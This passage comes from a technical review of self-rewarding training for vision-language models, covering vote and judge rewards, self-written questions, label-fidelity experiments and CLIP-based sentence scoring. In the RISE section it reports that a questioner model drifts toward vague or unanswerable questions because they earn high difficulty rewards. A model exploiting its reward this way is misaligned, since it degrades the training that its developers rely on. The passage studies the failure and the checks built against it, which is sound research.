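| None (untrained) | 25.0 | 20.3 |
| Vote | 27.5 | 21.4 |
| Soft agreement alone | 25.2 | 20.5 |
| Judge alone | 27.3 | 21.1 |
| Vote and judge | 28.4 | 22.7 |
| Soft agreement and judge | 30.1 | 23.7 |
| Soft agreement and judge, new normalisation | 30.9 | 24.2 |

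Soft agreement alone barely improved accuracy, so preserving variety isn't enough. The judge alone did about as well as voting, but training became unstable and the responses grew noticeably longer. Combining the two worked better than either alone.

An adjustment of a few per cent adds about five points to soft agreement, which is surprising. Part of the gain may arise because ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When all eight samples agree, their rewards differ only by the judge's small adjustments. Dividing by a tiny standard deviation enlarges these differences to the usual scale, so training on those questions follows the judge's ranking of the reasoning. However, the new normalisation doesn't divide in this way, and it scored slightly higher.

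The full method also preserved more variety than voting did. Pass@10 on MathVision was 0.64, close to the untrained model's 0.66. ChartQA accuracy either rose or stayed within half a point of its starting value. Training took 1.4 times as long as it did with voting. The method still uses human-written questions and a scoring rubric from the researchers.

### When the model also writes the questions

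Images without questions are far more plentiful than images with good questions, so several teams have the model write the questions too. In the simplest version, the untrained model writes all the questions once, before training starts. Wei and colleagues tried this with the images from their three collections and reached averages between 52.16 and 52.67, compared with 51.23 to 53.17 for the original questions. Training on the new questions worked about as well even though some contained hallucinations. Averages were similar in a second variant, which uses human labels again because the model sees the original question and its answer while writing.

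Later methods also train the question writer, so that the questions become harder as the solver improves. Because the correct answers are unknown, these methods usually reward each question according to how uncertain the solver is about it.

In *VisPlay*, He, Huang and colleagues (2025) start a questioner and a solver from the same model and train them in turn with GRPO. The questioner's reward for a question is $1 - |2c - 1|$, where $c$ is the share of the solver's samples that give the most common answer. The reward is highest when half of the samples agree and zero when all of them do. A program subtracts a penalty from this reward for near-duplicate questions about the same image. The solver then trains with majority-vote answers as labels, using only questions with $c$ between 0.25 and 0.75. The method needs images, but no human questions or answers. The team used about 47,000 images.

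Using another model, ChatGLM-Flash, as the oracle, He and colleagues estimated that 72% of the vote labels were right in the first round, 65% in the second and 61% in the third. This label drift occurred even though the solver's accuracy on the first round's questions rose from 39.0% before training to 49.0% after the third round. The labels became less accurate because the questions got harder faster than the solver improved.

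VisPlay's reported gains are large but hard to interpret. Over three rounds, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on seven benchmarks rose from 40.41 to 44.53, fell to 40.97, then rose to 48.61. But the untrained model scored only 23.10 on MMMU, where guessing among four options would give about 25. In *RISE*, Xu, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured the same untrained model at 49.71. When they reran VisPlay, the changes on seven benchmarks ranged from −0.40 to +4.59 points. Part of the original gain probably came from answers becoming easier to extract or score.

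*EvoLMM* (Thawakar, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar pair of roles, each a small set of weights added to the same frozen model. The solver's reward rises smoothly with the share of its five samples that agree, and falls when it writes long text before the answer. The questioner's reward depends on how much the five answers vary. It is almost the full reward for a 3–1–1 split, about 0.04 when all five agree, and about 0.13 when all five differ. Training used about 6,000 images from existing chart, diagram and geometry collections, without the questions that came with them.

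ChartQA accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.7% and MathVision accuracy from 23.9% to 24.8%. With a vote reward instead, ChartQA reached 84.6% and MathVision fell to 22.5%. This conflicts with the ablation by Wu and colleagues, in which voting beat soft agreement. The two experiments differ in several ways, including who wrote the questions, so neither shows which reward is better in general. When Thawakar and colleagues updated all of the model's weights, the gains nearly vanished and the questioner sometimes began writing repetitive questions.

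### How self-written questions degrade

Xu and colleagues studied this collapse and designed RISE to prevent it. Their difficulty score for a question is

$$d = \min(c,\ 1 - c)$$

where $c$ is again the share of samples that give the commonest answer, now out of ten. If five samples agree, the score is 0.5. If nine agree, it is 0.1, and if all ten agree, it is zero. The score is exactly half of VisPlay's reward for uncertainty, so both methods favour the same questions.

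The difficulty score measures disagreement among sampled answers, and a question can cause disagreement without being a useful exercise. Samples disagree on hard questions with definite answers, but also on vague questions and ones that can't be answered from the image. For instance, almost any solver would give varying guesses for the weight of a parked lorry. Such questions are also easier to write than hard, answerable ones because they require very little understanding of the image. A questioner that learns only from the difficulty score therefore drifts towards them.

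When Xu and colleagues trained without controls, the questions degraded in two ways. First, they lost their connection to the image, and many asked for arbitrary estimates of quantities or physical values that nobody could determine from a single picture. Late in training, fewer than 10% of the questions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B were both valid and correctly labelled, compared with about 30% for the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B. Second, the questions became narrow. Counting and calculation displaced other skills because they most easily received high difficulty scores.

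Both problems harm the solver. A vote on an unanswerable question still produces a winning answer, and training rewards the solver for repeating it. The solver learns to give a confident number when it should say that the image doesn't show the answer.

### The controls in RISE

RISE starts the questioner and the solver from the same model and repeats a short cycle:

1. Train the questioner for five steps. Each question comes with a declared skill from a list of six, such as fine-grained perception, logical reasoning or mathematics and counting.
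2. Have the updated questioner write new questions, and label each one by a vote of ten solver samples.
3. Discard questions with $c$ below 0.3 or above 0.8, then discard those that fail a check of the question or of the winning answer.
4. Draw about equally from the six skills, and train the solver for five steps on what remains.

The current solver performs both checks in step 3. In the first, it receives the image, the question and the declared skill, and decides whether the question makes sense, whether it can be answered from the image alone and whether it matches the skill. In the second, it receives the winning answer and decides whether that answer is correct. Xu and colleagues don't let the questioner check its own questions because it would have an incentive to approve them.

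The first check also enters the questioner's reward:

$$r_q = d + 0.2\,v + 0.2\,b$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the question passes and 0 if it fails, and $b$ is a bonus for neglected skills. A question in the wrong format gets −1 instead. The bonus compares the recent number of questions for the declared skill, $n_k$, with the average over all six skills, $\bar{n}$:

$$b = \max\left(\frac{\bar{n} - n_k}{\bar{n}},\ 0\right)$$

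Suppose the last 60 questions included 35 on mathematics and counting and 5 on each of the other five skills. The average is 10 per skill, so a new question on one of those five skills has $b = 0.5$ and earns an extra 0.1, while another question on mathematics and counting earns no bonus.

The reward only partly removes the incentive to write bad questions. Without the bonus, an invalid question that splits the samples evenly earns 0.5, while a valid one on which eight of ten samples agree earns 0.4. The filter in step 3 matters more, because it keeps invalid questions out of the solver's training data even when the questioner was rewarded for them.

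RISE uses the same source of images as VisPlay but ignores the accompanying questions and answers. People chose the images and supplied the list of skills, their definitions, and the prompts for the checks. Under one of these prompts, a question that depends on counting can be classified only as mathematics.

### What RISE gained, and from which parts

After 60 steps, the average over seven benchmarks rose from 48.17 to 52.26 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 53.38 to 57.37 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Both models improved on every benchmark. The largest gain was on MathVision, where Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 27.32 to 36.10. Qwen2.5-VL-7B made most of its improvement in the first 20 steps, which brought its average to 51.20. Xu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the labels. Training on votes moves a model's single answers towards its majority answer, so there is less left to gain as the two converge.

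The ablation on Qwen2.5-VL-7B tests the checks separately from how often training alternates between the questioner and the solver. In the slow version, each trains for 20 steps before switching. Only the last row includes skill balancing.

| Version | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow alternation, no checks | 49.58 | 50.32 | 49.96 |
| Fast alternation, no checks | 50.43 | 50.42 | 44.85 |
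| Slow alternation, with checks | 49.81 | 50.80 | 50.80 |
| Fast alternation, with checks | 50.64 | 51.65 | 51.71 |
| Full RISE | 51.20 | 51.74 | 52.26 |

Without checks, fast alternation raised the score early and then lowered it to more than three points below the untrained model's. A questioner that receives fresh feedback every five steps also learns faster which bad questions earn a reward. The score collapsed only between steps 40 and 60, so an experiment that stopped at step 40 would not have shown it. With slow alternation, leaving out the checks lowered the final score by less than a point.

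Faster alternation wasn't always better, even with the checks in place. Switching after every step gave the highest score at step 20 among the versions without skill balancing (50.94), but the score then fell to 50.71. Xu and colleagues suggest that the questioner was adapting to temporary weaknesses of a solver that kept changing.

Qwen3-VL-8B didn't collapse without the checks, scoring 56.19 compared with 57.37 for full RISE. Removing skill balancing gave 56.36, and slow alternation gave 55.65. This stronger model had kept more valid questions in its data without help, which probably explains why it needed the checks less. The checks therefore helped the weaker model most, even though it might be expected to perform them worst.

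Some wrong labels do little harm, and Xu and colleagues propose that this is because the solver still practises looking at details, comparing objects and reasoning in steps. They base this on reading some of the responses. Training on random labels for comparison would show how much of the gain comes from practice alone, but they did not do this.

### Whether a judge with the same weights can catch shared errors

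A solver that checks its own votes may repeat the mistakes it made when voting. To measure this, Xu and colleagues had a separate model, Qwen3.5-Plus, judge which samples from the Qwen3-VL-8B run were valid and correct. By Qwen3.5-Plus's verdicts, the solver's checks caught about 90% of the bad samples in most stages, but only about 70% of the samples they flagged were bad, so they also discarded many good ones. Neither figure declined clearly during training.

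How much this helps depends on how many samples were bad initially. If 50 of 100 were bad, such a check would catch 45 of them and wrongly discard about 19 good ones. About 36 samples would remain, 5 of them bad (14%). But if 70 of the 100 were bad, flagging samples at random would be right 70% of the time, as often as the check. Qwen3.5-Plus is also from the same model family as the solver, so it may share some of the solver's errors and count them as correct.

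The measurement combines two tasks, recognising unanswerable questions and checking the winning answer, and shared weights probably affect them differently. A solver can recognise that a photograph doesn't show a lorry's weight without knowing the weight, often from the wording of the question alone, even if it would have guessed a number when asked directly. Checking the winning answer is harder to separate from producing it. If eight of ten samples count three stripes on the four-stripe shoe, the question is valid and $c$ is 0.8, so it passes the filter. The solver then checks "three" using the same encoder and language prior that produced it. Because the 90% figure covers both kinds of error, it can't show how many wrong answers to valid questions get through.

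Wu and colleagues provide more direct evidence on answers by comparing the answer that won the vote with the answer the frozen judge scored highest on average, using a batch of Geometry3K questions. The two matched on 41.2% of questions before training and 73.8% after. The vote's accuracy rose less, from 36.3% to 48.6%, and the accuracy of the judge's choice rose from 40.2% to 50.3%. After training, the vote and the judge must have chosen the same wrong answer on at least 25% of questions, because they matched on 73.8% and the vote was right on only 48.6%. The same calculation for before training gives a minimum of only 5%, although the true share may have been higher. Greater agreement between the solver and its judge is therefore weak evidence that the labels are improving.

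One of their failure cases shows how this happens. A square has sides of 9 feet, and the corners of a second, tilted square divide each side in the ratio 1:2. The tilted square's side is the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 6 feet, so its area is 9 + 36 = 45 square feet. The model instead subtracted 3 from 9, took the result as the tilted square's side and answered 36. Most sampled answers contained this mistake, the judge scored it highly, and the model still answered 36 after training.

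The evidence better supports using shared-weight checks to remove bad questions than to correct wrong answers. Using questions whose answers a program can compute avoids wrong answers, but this works only for images that suit such a program. RISE updates its judge with the solver, so the judge can improve but can also pick up the solver's new errors. Wu and colleagues instead keep their judge frozen, which protects it from new errors but preserves the old ones. They name this ceiling on the judge's quality as their method's main limitation. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues have compared frozen and co-trained judges under controlled conditions.

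## How wrong labels feed back into the model that makes them

In a self-rewarding loop, the model that learns from a wrong label also produces the next labels. A wrong label can therefore do more damage than it would in an ordinary dataset, where labels stay fixed during training. The experiments that isolate this feedback all used text-only models, and there is much less evidence from vision-language models.

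### From one wrong label to the next

When the model judges "three" to be the better answer for the four-stripe shoe, DPO training on that label changes weights that the model uses both to answer and to judge. After the update, the model is more likely to write "three" about a similar shoe. It may also be more likely to accept "three" as a judge, because both tasks use the same association between the brand and the number. In the next round, more of the sampled answers contain the error, and the judge catches fewer of them.

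The strength of this feedback depends on how the model makes its labels. When the model scores answers by likelihood, an update that doubles the probability of the wrong answer "three" relative to "four" also doubles its lead in the next ranking. Majority votes behave similarly because they come directly from the sampled answers. The feedback can be weaker with a prompted judge, because the judge responds to a different prompt and its verdicts don't necessarily change when the answers do. For pairs made by damaging the image, a fixed rule determines which answer is better, so training changes only the answers to which the rule applies.

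The same feedback can also reinforce correct answers. If the label for the shoe were correct, the model would become more likely to answer "four" and to accept that answer when it judges later responses. Predicting whether the loop will improve or worsen the model requires knowing how often its labels are right.

### Self-reward fidelity

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues define self-reward fidelity (SRF) as

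$$\text{SRF}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,1 - |o(x,y) - r_\theta(x,y)|\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is a question and $y$ is an answer written by the current model, whose weights are $\theta$. The oracle gives the answer a score $o(x,y)$ and the model gives it a score $r_\theta(x,y)$, both between 0 and 1. If the scores are yes-or-no verdicts, fidelity is the share of answers on which the two agree. Answer quality is the average of $o(x,y)$, so it uses only the oracle's scores.

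Readers need to consider the two figures together, because a judge that accepts every answer has a fidelity equal to the answer quality, even though its verdicts don't separate good answers from bad ones.

Fidelity also depends on the answers the model currently writes. It can fall even if the judge stays the same, because training may produce answers that are harder to judge. Tests on a fixed set of other people's answers don't measure this. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports one such test, of how often a text-only self-rewarding model agreed with human judgements on Open Assistant data. Agreement over four rounds was 63.0%, 64.1%, 60.2% and 61.5%, with no clear trend, whereas Yuan and colleagues' model had improved on similar data.

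Measuring fidelity requires only a small number of oracle labels. For one trained model with a fidelity of 91.1%, Zhu and colleagues' estimates from samples of 256 labelled answers averaged 91.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. With 32 labels, the standard deviation was 3.0 points, so 32 labels are enough to detect a collapse but not a drop of a few points.

### Flipping labels on purpose

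Zhu and colleagues varied fidelity directly to find out how much of it a loop needs. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, for three rounds with the recipe of Yuan and colleagues. The questions came from a safety dataset, and some asked for harmful help. The model wrote five answers to each question and judged each one safe or unsafe. To count as safe, an answer had to refuse a harmful request directly or, if the request was harmless, contain no dangerous information. GPT-5 served as the oracle.

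The unmodified model had an answer quality of 89.9% and a fidelity of 84.8%. The researchers then reversed a random share of the labels that agreed with GPT-5. Reversing 5% of these labels, for instance, reduces fidelity to 84.8% × 0.95 ≈ 80.6%.

| Correct labels flipped | Initial fidelity | Answer quality after three rounds | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 92.2% | +2.3 |
| 5% | 80.6% | 90.2% | +0.3 |
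| 10% | 76.3% | 83.8% | −6.1 |
| 15% | 72.1% | 76.6% | −13.3 |
| 60% | 33.9% | 55.6% | −34.3 |
| 80% | 17.0% | 11.6% | −78.3 |

The collapse in the last row is unsurprising, because with 83% of the labels wrong, training mostly rewards answers that GPT-5 considers unsafe. The middle rows are more informative, because a drop in fidelity from 80.6% to 72.1% turned a small gain into a large decline even though most of the labels were still right. Zhu and colleagues call this range a phase-transition region, but the term may suggest a sharper boundary than a few training runs can establish.

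The judge got worse along with the answers. After three rounds, fidelity was 91.1% with no labels flipped, 61.2% with 60% flipped, and 43.8% with 80% flipped. When the researchers instead corrected some of the model's wrong labels, quality rose to as much as 95.6% and fidelity to 95.0%.

A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, collapsed without any added noise. Its answer quality started at 88.6%, almost the same as the larger model's, but fell to 45.4%. Its judging was worse from the start, with a fidelity of only 71.8%. Correcting 10% or 20% of its wrong labels raised initial fidelity to about 75% or 77% but still didn't produce a lasting gain in quality. Quality improved only when the researchers corrected at least 30%, and then only for one or two rounds. The quality of a model's answers is therefore a poor guide to whether it is ready to train on its own judgments.

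By the end, the small model's fidelity had fallen to 44.4%, almost equal to its answer quality. The two figures would match if the model approved nearly every answer, or if only about half of its rejections were correct. In either case, its verdicts no longer separated safe answers from unsafe ones.

The required fidelity depends on the model and the task. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, Qwen3-4B started with an answer quality of 62.4% but a fidelity of 89.4%. Three rounds raised these to 69.6% and 91.0%. The Llama models lost fidelity on the same test without any interference.

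The flips were also random, whereas a model's own errors follow a pattern. If a vision-language model miscounts stripes because it recognizes the brand, it will mislabel many similar images in the same direction, and the resulting updates will reinforce each other. These errors could therefore do more harm than random flips at the same fidelity.

### Holding the judge fixed

Wrong labels can harm any kind of training, so these declines don't by themselves prove that feedback caused them. Zhu and colleagues tested for feedback with a frozen judge. They flipped labels only in the first round and gave two copies of Llama-3.1-8B the same first update. After that, one copy judged its own answers with its current weights. The other also kept training and generating new answers, but a saved copy of the starting model judged them.

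If the self-judging runs are the same as those in the previous table, we can find the effect of the shared first update by subtraction. All changes below are in points of answer quality.

| Initial fidelity | First update (both copies) | Next two rounds, co-trained judge | Next two rounds, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
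| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

At 72.1% initial fidelity, the wrong labels directly lowered quality by about half a point, and the feedback lowered it by another 12.8 points. At 80.6% and 76.3%, quality rose after the first update and fell afterwards, so an experiment that stopped after one round would have looked successful. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because most come from single runs, and the co-trained judge lowered quality by less at 67.8% (9.2 points) than at 72.1%, despite the lower initial fidelity.

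The frozen judge was never trained on the flipped labels, so from the second round onwards its labels were of roughly the original quality, and the answers mostly stopped getting worse. The gap between the two copies arose because the co-trained judge had learned from the flipped labels and its later labels were worse as a result. The control doesn't show that freezing helps a judge that is poor to begin with. Llama-3.2-3B was poor from the start, and freezing would have kept it that way, though Zhu and colleagues did not report that experiment.

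Freezing the judge also removes the benefits of feedback. With no flipped labels, the copy with the frozen judge reached 91.5%, slightly below the self-judging copy's 92.2%. The frozen judge's fidelity on newly written answers stayed at 84.8%, while the co-trained judge's rose to 91.1%.

### Why training on answers changes the verdicts

Zhu and colleagues explain the link between answering and judging with two losses that depend on the same weights. The answering loss $L_{\text{AQ}}$ falls as the model comes to favour better answers. The judging loss $L_{\text{SRF}}$ falls as it becomes more likely to give the oracle's verdict. The gradient of a loss points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. One step of size $\eta$ on the answering loss is

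$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{AQ}}(\theta_t)$$

This step also changes the judging loss, by approximately

$$L_{\text{SRF}}(\theta_{t+1}) - L_{\text{SRF}}(\theta_t) \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla L_{\text{SRF}}, \nabla L_{\text{AQ}} \rangle$$

The term in angle brackets is the inner product of the two gradients. It is positive when they point broadly the same way and negative when they point in opposing directions. The first proposition states that if

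$$\langle \nabla L_{\text{AQ}}, \nabla L_{\text{SRF}} \rangle > 0$$

then a sufficiently small step on the answering loss also lowers the judging loss. With good labels, learning to answer can therefore improve the judge.

The second proposition replaces the answering loss with $\tilde{L}_{\text{AQ}}$, the loss computed from unreliable labels. If, for some $\gamma > 0$,

$$\langle \nabla L_{\text{SRF}}, \nabla \tilde{L}_{\text{AQ}} \rangle \le -\gamma$$

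then the step raises the judging loss for every step size in the range

$$0 < \eta < \frac{2\gamma}{B\,\lVert \nabla \tilde{L}_{\text{AQ}} \rVert^2}$$

where $B$ limits how quickly the gradient of the judging loss can change.

Consider a model with only two weights. Let the judging gradient be (1, 0) and the answering gradient (0.6, 0.8). Their inner product is 0.6, so a step of size 0.01 along the answering gradient lowers the judging loss by about 0.006. Suppose wrong labels add (−1, 0) to the answering gradient, which becomes (−0.4, 0.8). Its inner product with the judging gradient is then −0.4, and the same size step raises the judging loss by about 0.004. Its inner product with the original answering gradient is still 0.40, so the update improves the answers while making the judge worse. This would fit the runs at 80.6% and 76.3%, in which quality rose once and then fell.

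Zhu and colleagues measured these gradients and found that those for answering and judging generally pointed in the same direction. In stress tests that changed only the training prompts, the loop's updates tended to push toward worse judging, and answer quality fell.

Both propositions cover a single step. They assume that the gradients agree or conflict, but low fidelity does not guarantee a conflict. They also hold the batch of answers fixed, although the updated model will generate different ones. Proving that a loop must collapse would require a rule for how one round's label errors affect the next round's labels.

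Suppose, as an invented example, that each round moves fidelity away from 80% by half of its current distance from 80%. A loop that starts at 85% rises to 87.5% and then 91.3%, while one that starts at 75% drops to 72.5% and then 68.8%. Such a rule would produce a threshold like the one in the experiments, but Zhu and colleagues leave the derivation of a real one to future work.

### Size, tilt and coupling

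Fidelity measures how many verdicts are wrong, but the same number of errors can have different effects. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three properties of the errors in self-made rewards, again in text-only models. For a group of $G$ answers to one question, let $r_i$ be the reward that training uses for answer $i$, and $r_i^*$ the correct reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

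The size of the errors is the average distance between the two:

$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - r_i^*|$$

Averaged over questions, the noise equals one minus fidelity if the oracle's verdicts are the correct rewards. Suppose seven of ten samples count three stripes on the four-stripe shoe and three count four. Voting then rewards only the wrong answers, so the noise is 1. Rewarding each answer by its share of the samples gives a noise of 0.7. If the seven had been right instead, the noise would have been 0 for voting and 0.3 for shares. Confidence thus reduces the noise when the model is right but increases it when the model is wrong.

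The tilt shows whether the errors mostly reward wrong answers or mostly withhold reward from right ones. Let $FP$ be the average over-reward, $FN$ the average under-reward and $p$ the share of right answers. The measure is

$$\rho_{\text{symbias}} = \frac{FN}{FP} - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The last fraction is the ratio expected if errors affected right and wrong answers equally often. It equals 1 when half the answers are right. In that case, an average over-reward of 0.15 and an average under-reward of 0.05 give a tilt of 0.05/0.15 − 1 ≈ −0.67, where the negative sign indicates over-reward. Voting tends to over-reward because it makes mistakes only when a wrong answer wins, and the winning wrong answer has at least as many samples as the right one.

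The third measure compares the reward with $\tilde{r}_i$, the reward that the model's own samples alone would give:

$$\rho_{\text{selfbias}} = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - \tilde{r}_i|$$

When a single model votes on its own answers, the two rewards are identical and the coupling is 1. The coupling falls when the reward includes other information.

To separate the effects of these properties, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on generated arithmetic problems with known answers, adding errors of each kind to the correct rewards. More noise slowed learning, lowered the final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. At equal noise, over-reward did more harm than under-reward, and errors that depended on the model's own predictions did more harm than independent ones. These results support the suspicion that random label flips understate the damage from a model's real mistakes.

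In another experiment, the team trained on majority votes and used the known answers to correct some of the rewards:

| Correction during training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1% |
| All over-rewards | 96.0% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |

How GRPO uses rewards helps to explain the difference. When a wrong answer wins the vote, removing its reward leaves every sample at zero, so the question no longer affects training. Correcting all over-rewards therefore amounts to dropping every question with a wrong label. Correcting only the under-rewards means that the right and wrong answers are both rewarded, so training strengthens both. This is evidence for filtering out doubtful labels even when the right ones are unknown. However, over-rewards outnumber under-rewards in voting, so the table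 doesn't compare equal numbers of corrections.

Uncorrected voting also removed nearly all the variety from the model's answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right on 41.5% of single attempts and solved 89.2% of problems at least once in 16 attempts. After training on votes, the figures were 57.4% and 60.2%, so the extra 15 attempts added only 2.8 percentage points. Training on known answers gave 93.2% and 95.5%.

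Coupling is lower overall when a model judges its answers in words, but Tan and colleagues found that it can remain high on wrong answers, where it does the most harm. On competition mathematics, self-judging lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 25.7% to 13.4%, while voting raised it to 33.0%. As a remedy, they replace the single model with an ensemble that sets the rewards jointly.

### Training on the model's own mistakes

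Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the extreme case in which every label is one of the model's own mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 12,769 mathematics problems, each labelled with a wrong answer that the same model had generated beforehand. Earlier research had reported surprisingly good results from such data. Zhu and Kang attributed these results partly to contamination, since 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels failed their checks, mostly because the answers were correct. They removed those labels before training.

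The model earned 149% more reward on average from these wrong labels than from correct ones, so judging by average reward alone would have favored the worse run. The model already assigned the wrong answers high probability, so it could reproduce them without learning anything new. Its output entropy was also 9% lower on average, meaning that it narrowed earlier to fewer ways of answering. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop.

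Accuracy was lower than after training on correct labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500 and 10.0 points on AIME, two mathematics benchmarks. The trained model beat the untrained one only when each had a single attempt. With more attempts, it solved up to 6.1% fewer problems. Its responses were also shorter than those of the model trained on correct labels, at 932 tokens versus 1,343 on AIME.

Random integers used as labels hurt accuracy more than the model's own wrong answers did, pushing it well below the untrained model's level. The model's wrong answers helped about as much as, or somewhat less than, a reward that checked only whether the final answer was in the required format. These answers may still have taught the model to present an answer properly.

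These labels stayed fixed throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model's judgments change as it trains. Perhaps for that reason, accuracy fell gradually as the share of wrong labels rose. It was about 1.5 points lower with 10% wrong labels than with correct ones, and about 9.8 points lower with 100%. The self-judging Llama model declined steeply, though on a different task and with a different training method. The contrast fits the frozen-judge result, in which most of the loss came from changes in the judge.

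### Evidence from vision-language models

A brief search of the literature up to October 2026 found no study that uses a fixed set of questions to track how often a vision-language model's labels agree with an oracle's from round to round. The closest figures are for VisPlay's vote labels, whose estimated accuracy fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds, but the questions changed each round.

Harder questions probably explain only part of this fall. He and colleagues also tested the untrained model on all three sets, and its accuracy fell only from 39.0% on the first to 37.5% and 36.0% on the next two. The solver that labelled each set had improved, answering 39.0%, 42.5% and 41.5% of the questions correctly. Label accuracy therefore fell even though the labeller did slightly better on the questions it was labelling. This may be because its samples became more alike, so voting corrected fewer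 individual errors. The label and solver accuracies may also rest on different standards of correctness, since ChatGLM-Flash assessed only the labels.

Other studies report how accurate the labels are but not how that accuracy changes. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (Heakl, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a human evaluation in which 24% of majority-vote labels and 18% of model-judge labels were wrong. The corresponding accuracies, 76% and 82%, are in or near the range where Llama-3.1-8B went from improving to declining. But that range differed even between two text-only models, so it can't serve as a threshold for vision-language models.

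At least one small vision-language model has become less accurate over repeated rounds of training on its own labels. In *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025), the model generated seven lines of reasoning per example, learned from the consensus answer and then produced new labels with its updated weights. The paper suggests that the seven attempts were too similar, so that the consensus reflected the model's biases and each round amplified its early mistakes. This matches the feedback described by Zhu and colleagues, but the experiment measured only accuracy and did not check the labels separately.

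Vision-language models can also become better judges without human labels. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter vision-language model to judge, using comparisons the model had generated itself. Accuracy on two judging benchmarks rose by an average of 10% in the first round and about 3% in each later one, and the share of generated examples that passed the method's filter grew from 19% to 43% over four rounds. However, this training targeted judging directly. In most self-rewarding loops, the model trains only on its answers, and any change in its judging is a side effect.

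## Scoring each sentence against the image: Calibrated Self-Rewarding

When the model in training is also the only judge, wrong labels can make later labels worse. Calibrated Self-Rewarding (CSR), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in May 2024, scores every sentence of an answer both by how probable it was under the vision-language model and by how well it matches the image according to CLIP. Its reward gives most of the weight to the score from CLIP, a separate model that the training can't change. The quality of CSR's labels is therefore limited by how well CLIP can tell a true sentence from a false one.

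### How CLIP compares an image with a sentence

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that each turn their input into a single vector. OpenAI trained the two together on about 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the web. For a batch of $N$ such pairs, the loss for matching images to texts is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{100\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{100\,u_i\cdot v_j}}$$

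Here $u_i$ is the vector of image $i$ and $v_j$ is the vector of text $j$, both scaled to length 1. Their product $u_i \cdot v_j$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The factor 100 is the value a learned constant reached in the released models. The loss is lower when each image is more similar to its own text than to the other texts in the batch. The full loss also includes the reverse task, matching texts to images.

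Even a good description has a fairly low cosine. In an example from *Scaling Inference Time Search* (2025), the best match among three candidate sentences scored 0.2617. Small differences still matter because CLIP multiplies the cosine by 100. If two texts have cosines of 0.27 and 0.24, CLIP gives the first $e^3 \approx 20$ times the probability of the second.

A few months before CSR, *Seeing is Believing* (Deng, Chen and Hooi, 2024) found that CLIP similarity indicated hallucinated sentences better than the model's own token probabilities did. Its method used CLIP similarity to choose sentences as the model generated them, without any training. CSR uses the same signal to make training labels, so the model doesn't need CLIP after training.

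### From candidate sentences to a preference pair

The image score of a sentence $s$ is its cosine similarity to the image, multiplied by 100 and set to zero if negative:

$$R_I(s) = \max(100\cos(u, v_s),\ 0)$$

CSR combines this with the likelihood score $R_T(s)$ described earlier, which is the product of the sentence's token probabilities:

$$R(s) = \lambda R_I(s) + (1-\lambda) R_T(s), \qquad \lambda = 0.9$$

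One round of training works as follows.

1. For each image and prompt, the current model writes several candidate sentences, with a penalty that makes them differ from one another.
2. CSR scores each candidate and keeps some from the top of the ranking and some from the bottom.
3. The model continues from each of these until the answers are complete. This procedure is a sentence-level beam search.
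4. CSR adds up the sentence scores of each answer. The answer with the highest total becomes the chosen one and the answer with the lowest total becomes the rejected one.
5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, using the model from the previous round as the reference.

Ordinary beam search keeps only the best candidates. CSR also keeps bad ones, because it needs rejected answers and a poor opening sentence often leads to further errors. Resetting the reference each round lets the model move further from its starting point than a fixed reference would, since the penalty applies only to the distance from the previous round's model.

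In this invented example, a photograph shows a kettle and a plant on a kitchen counter. The table gives the scores for two candidate sentences, first as the plain cosine and then with the formula's factor of 100.

| Sentence | Likelihood | Cosine | Reward, plain cosine | Reward, cosine × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A kettle stands beside a toaster. | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.246 | 21.63 |
| A kettle stands beside a plant. | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.255 | 24.31 |

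Toasters are common in kitchens, so the false sentence has the higher likelihood. The image score ranks the true sentence higher. With plain cosines and equal weights, the false sentence scores 0.270 in total and the true one 0.195. The true sentence wins only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.86, but with the factor of 100 it wins at any $\lambda$ above about 0.06. The scale of the image score therefore matters as much as its weight.

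Adding up sentence scores favours answers with more sentences. With plain cosines, each extra sentence adds roughly 0.25 to the total, far more than the 0.009 difference between the two sentences in the table. A false answer with four sentences would usually score higher than a true answer with three.

### What the code and the reported rewards imply

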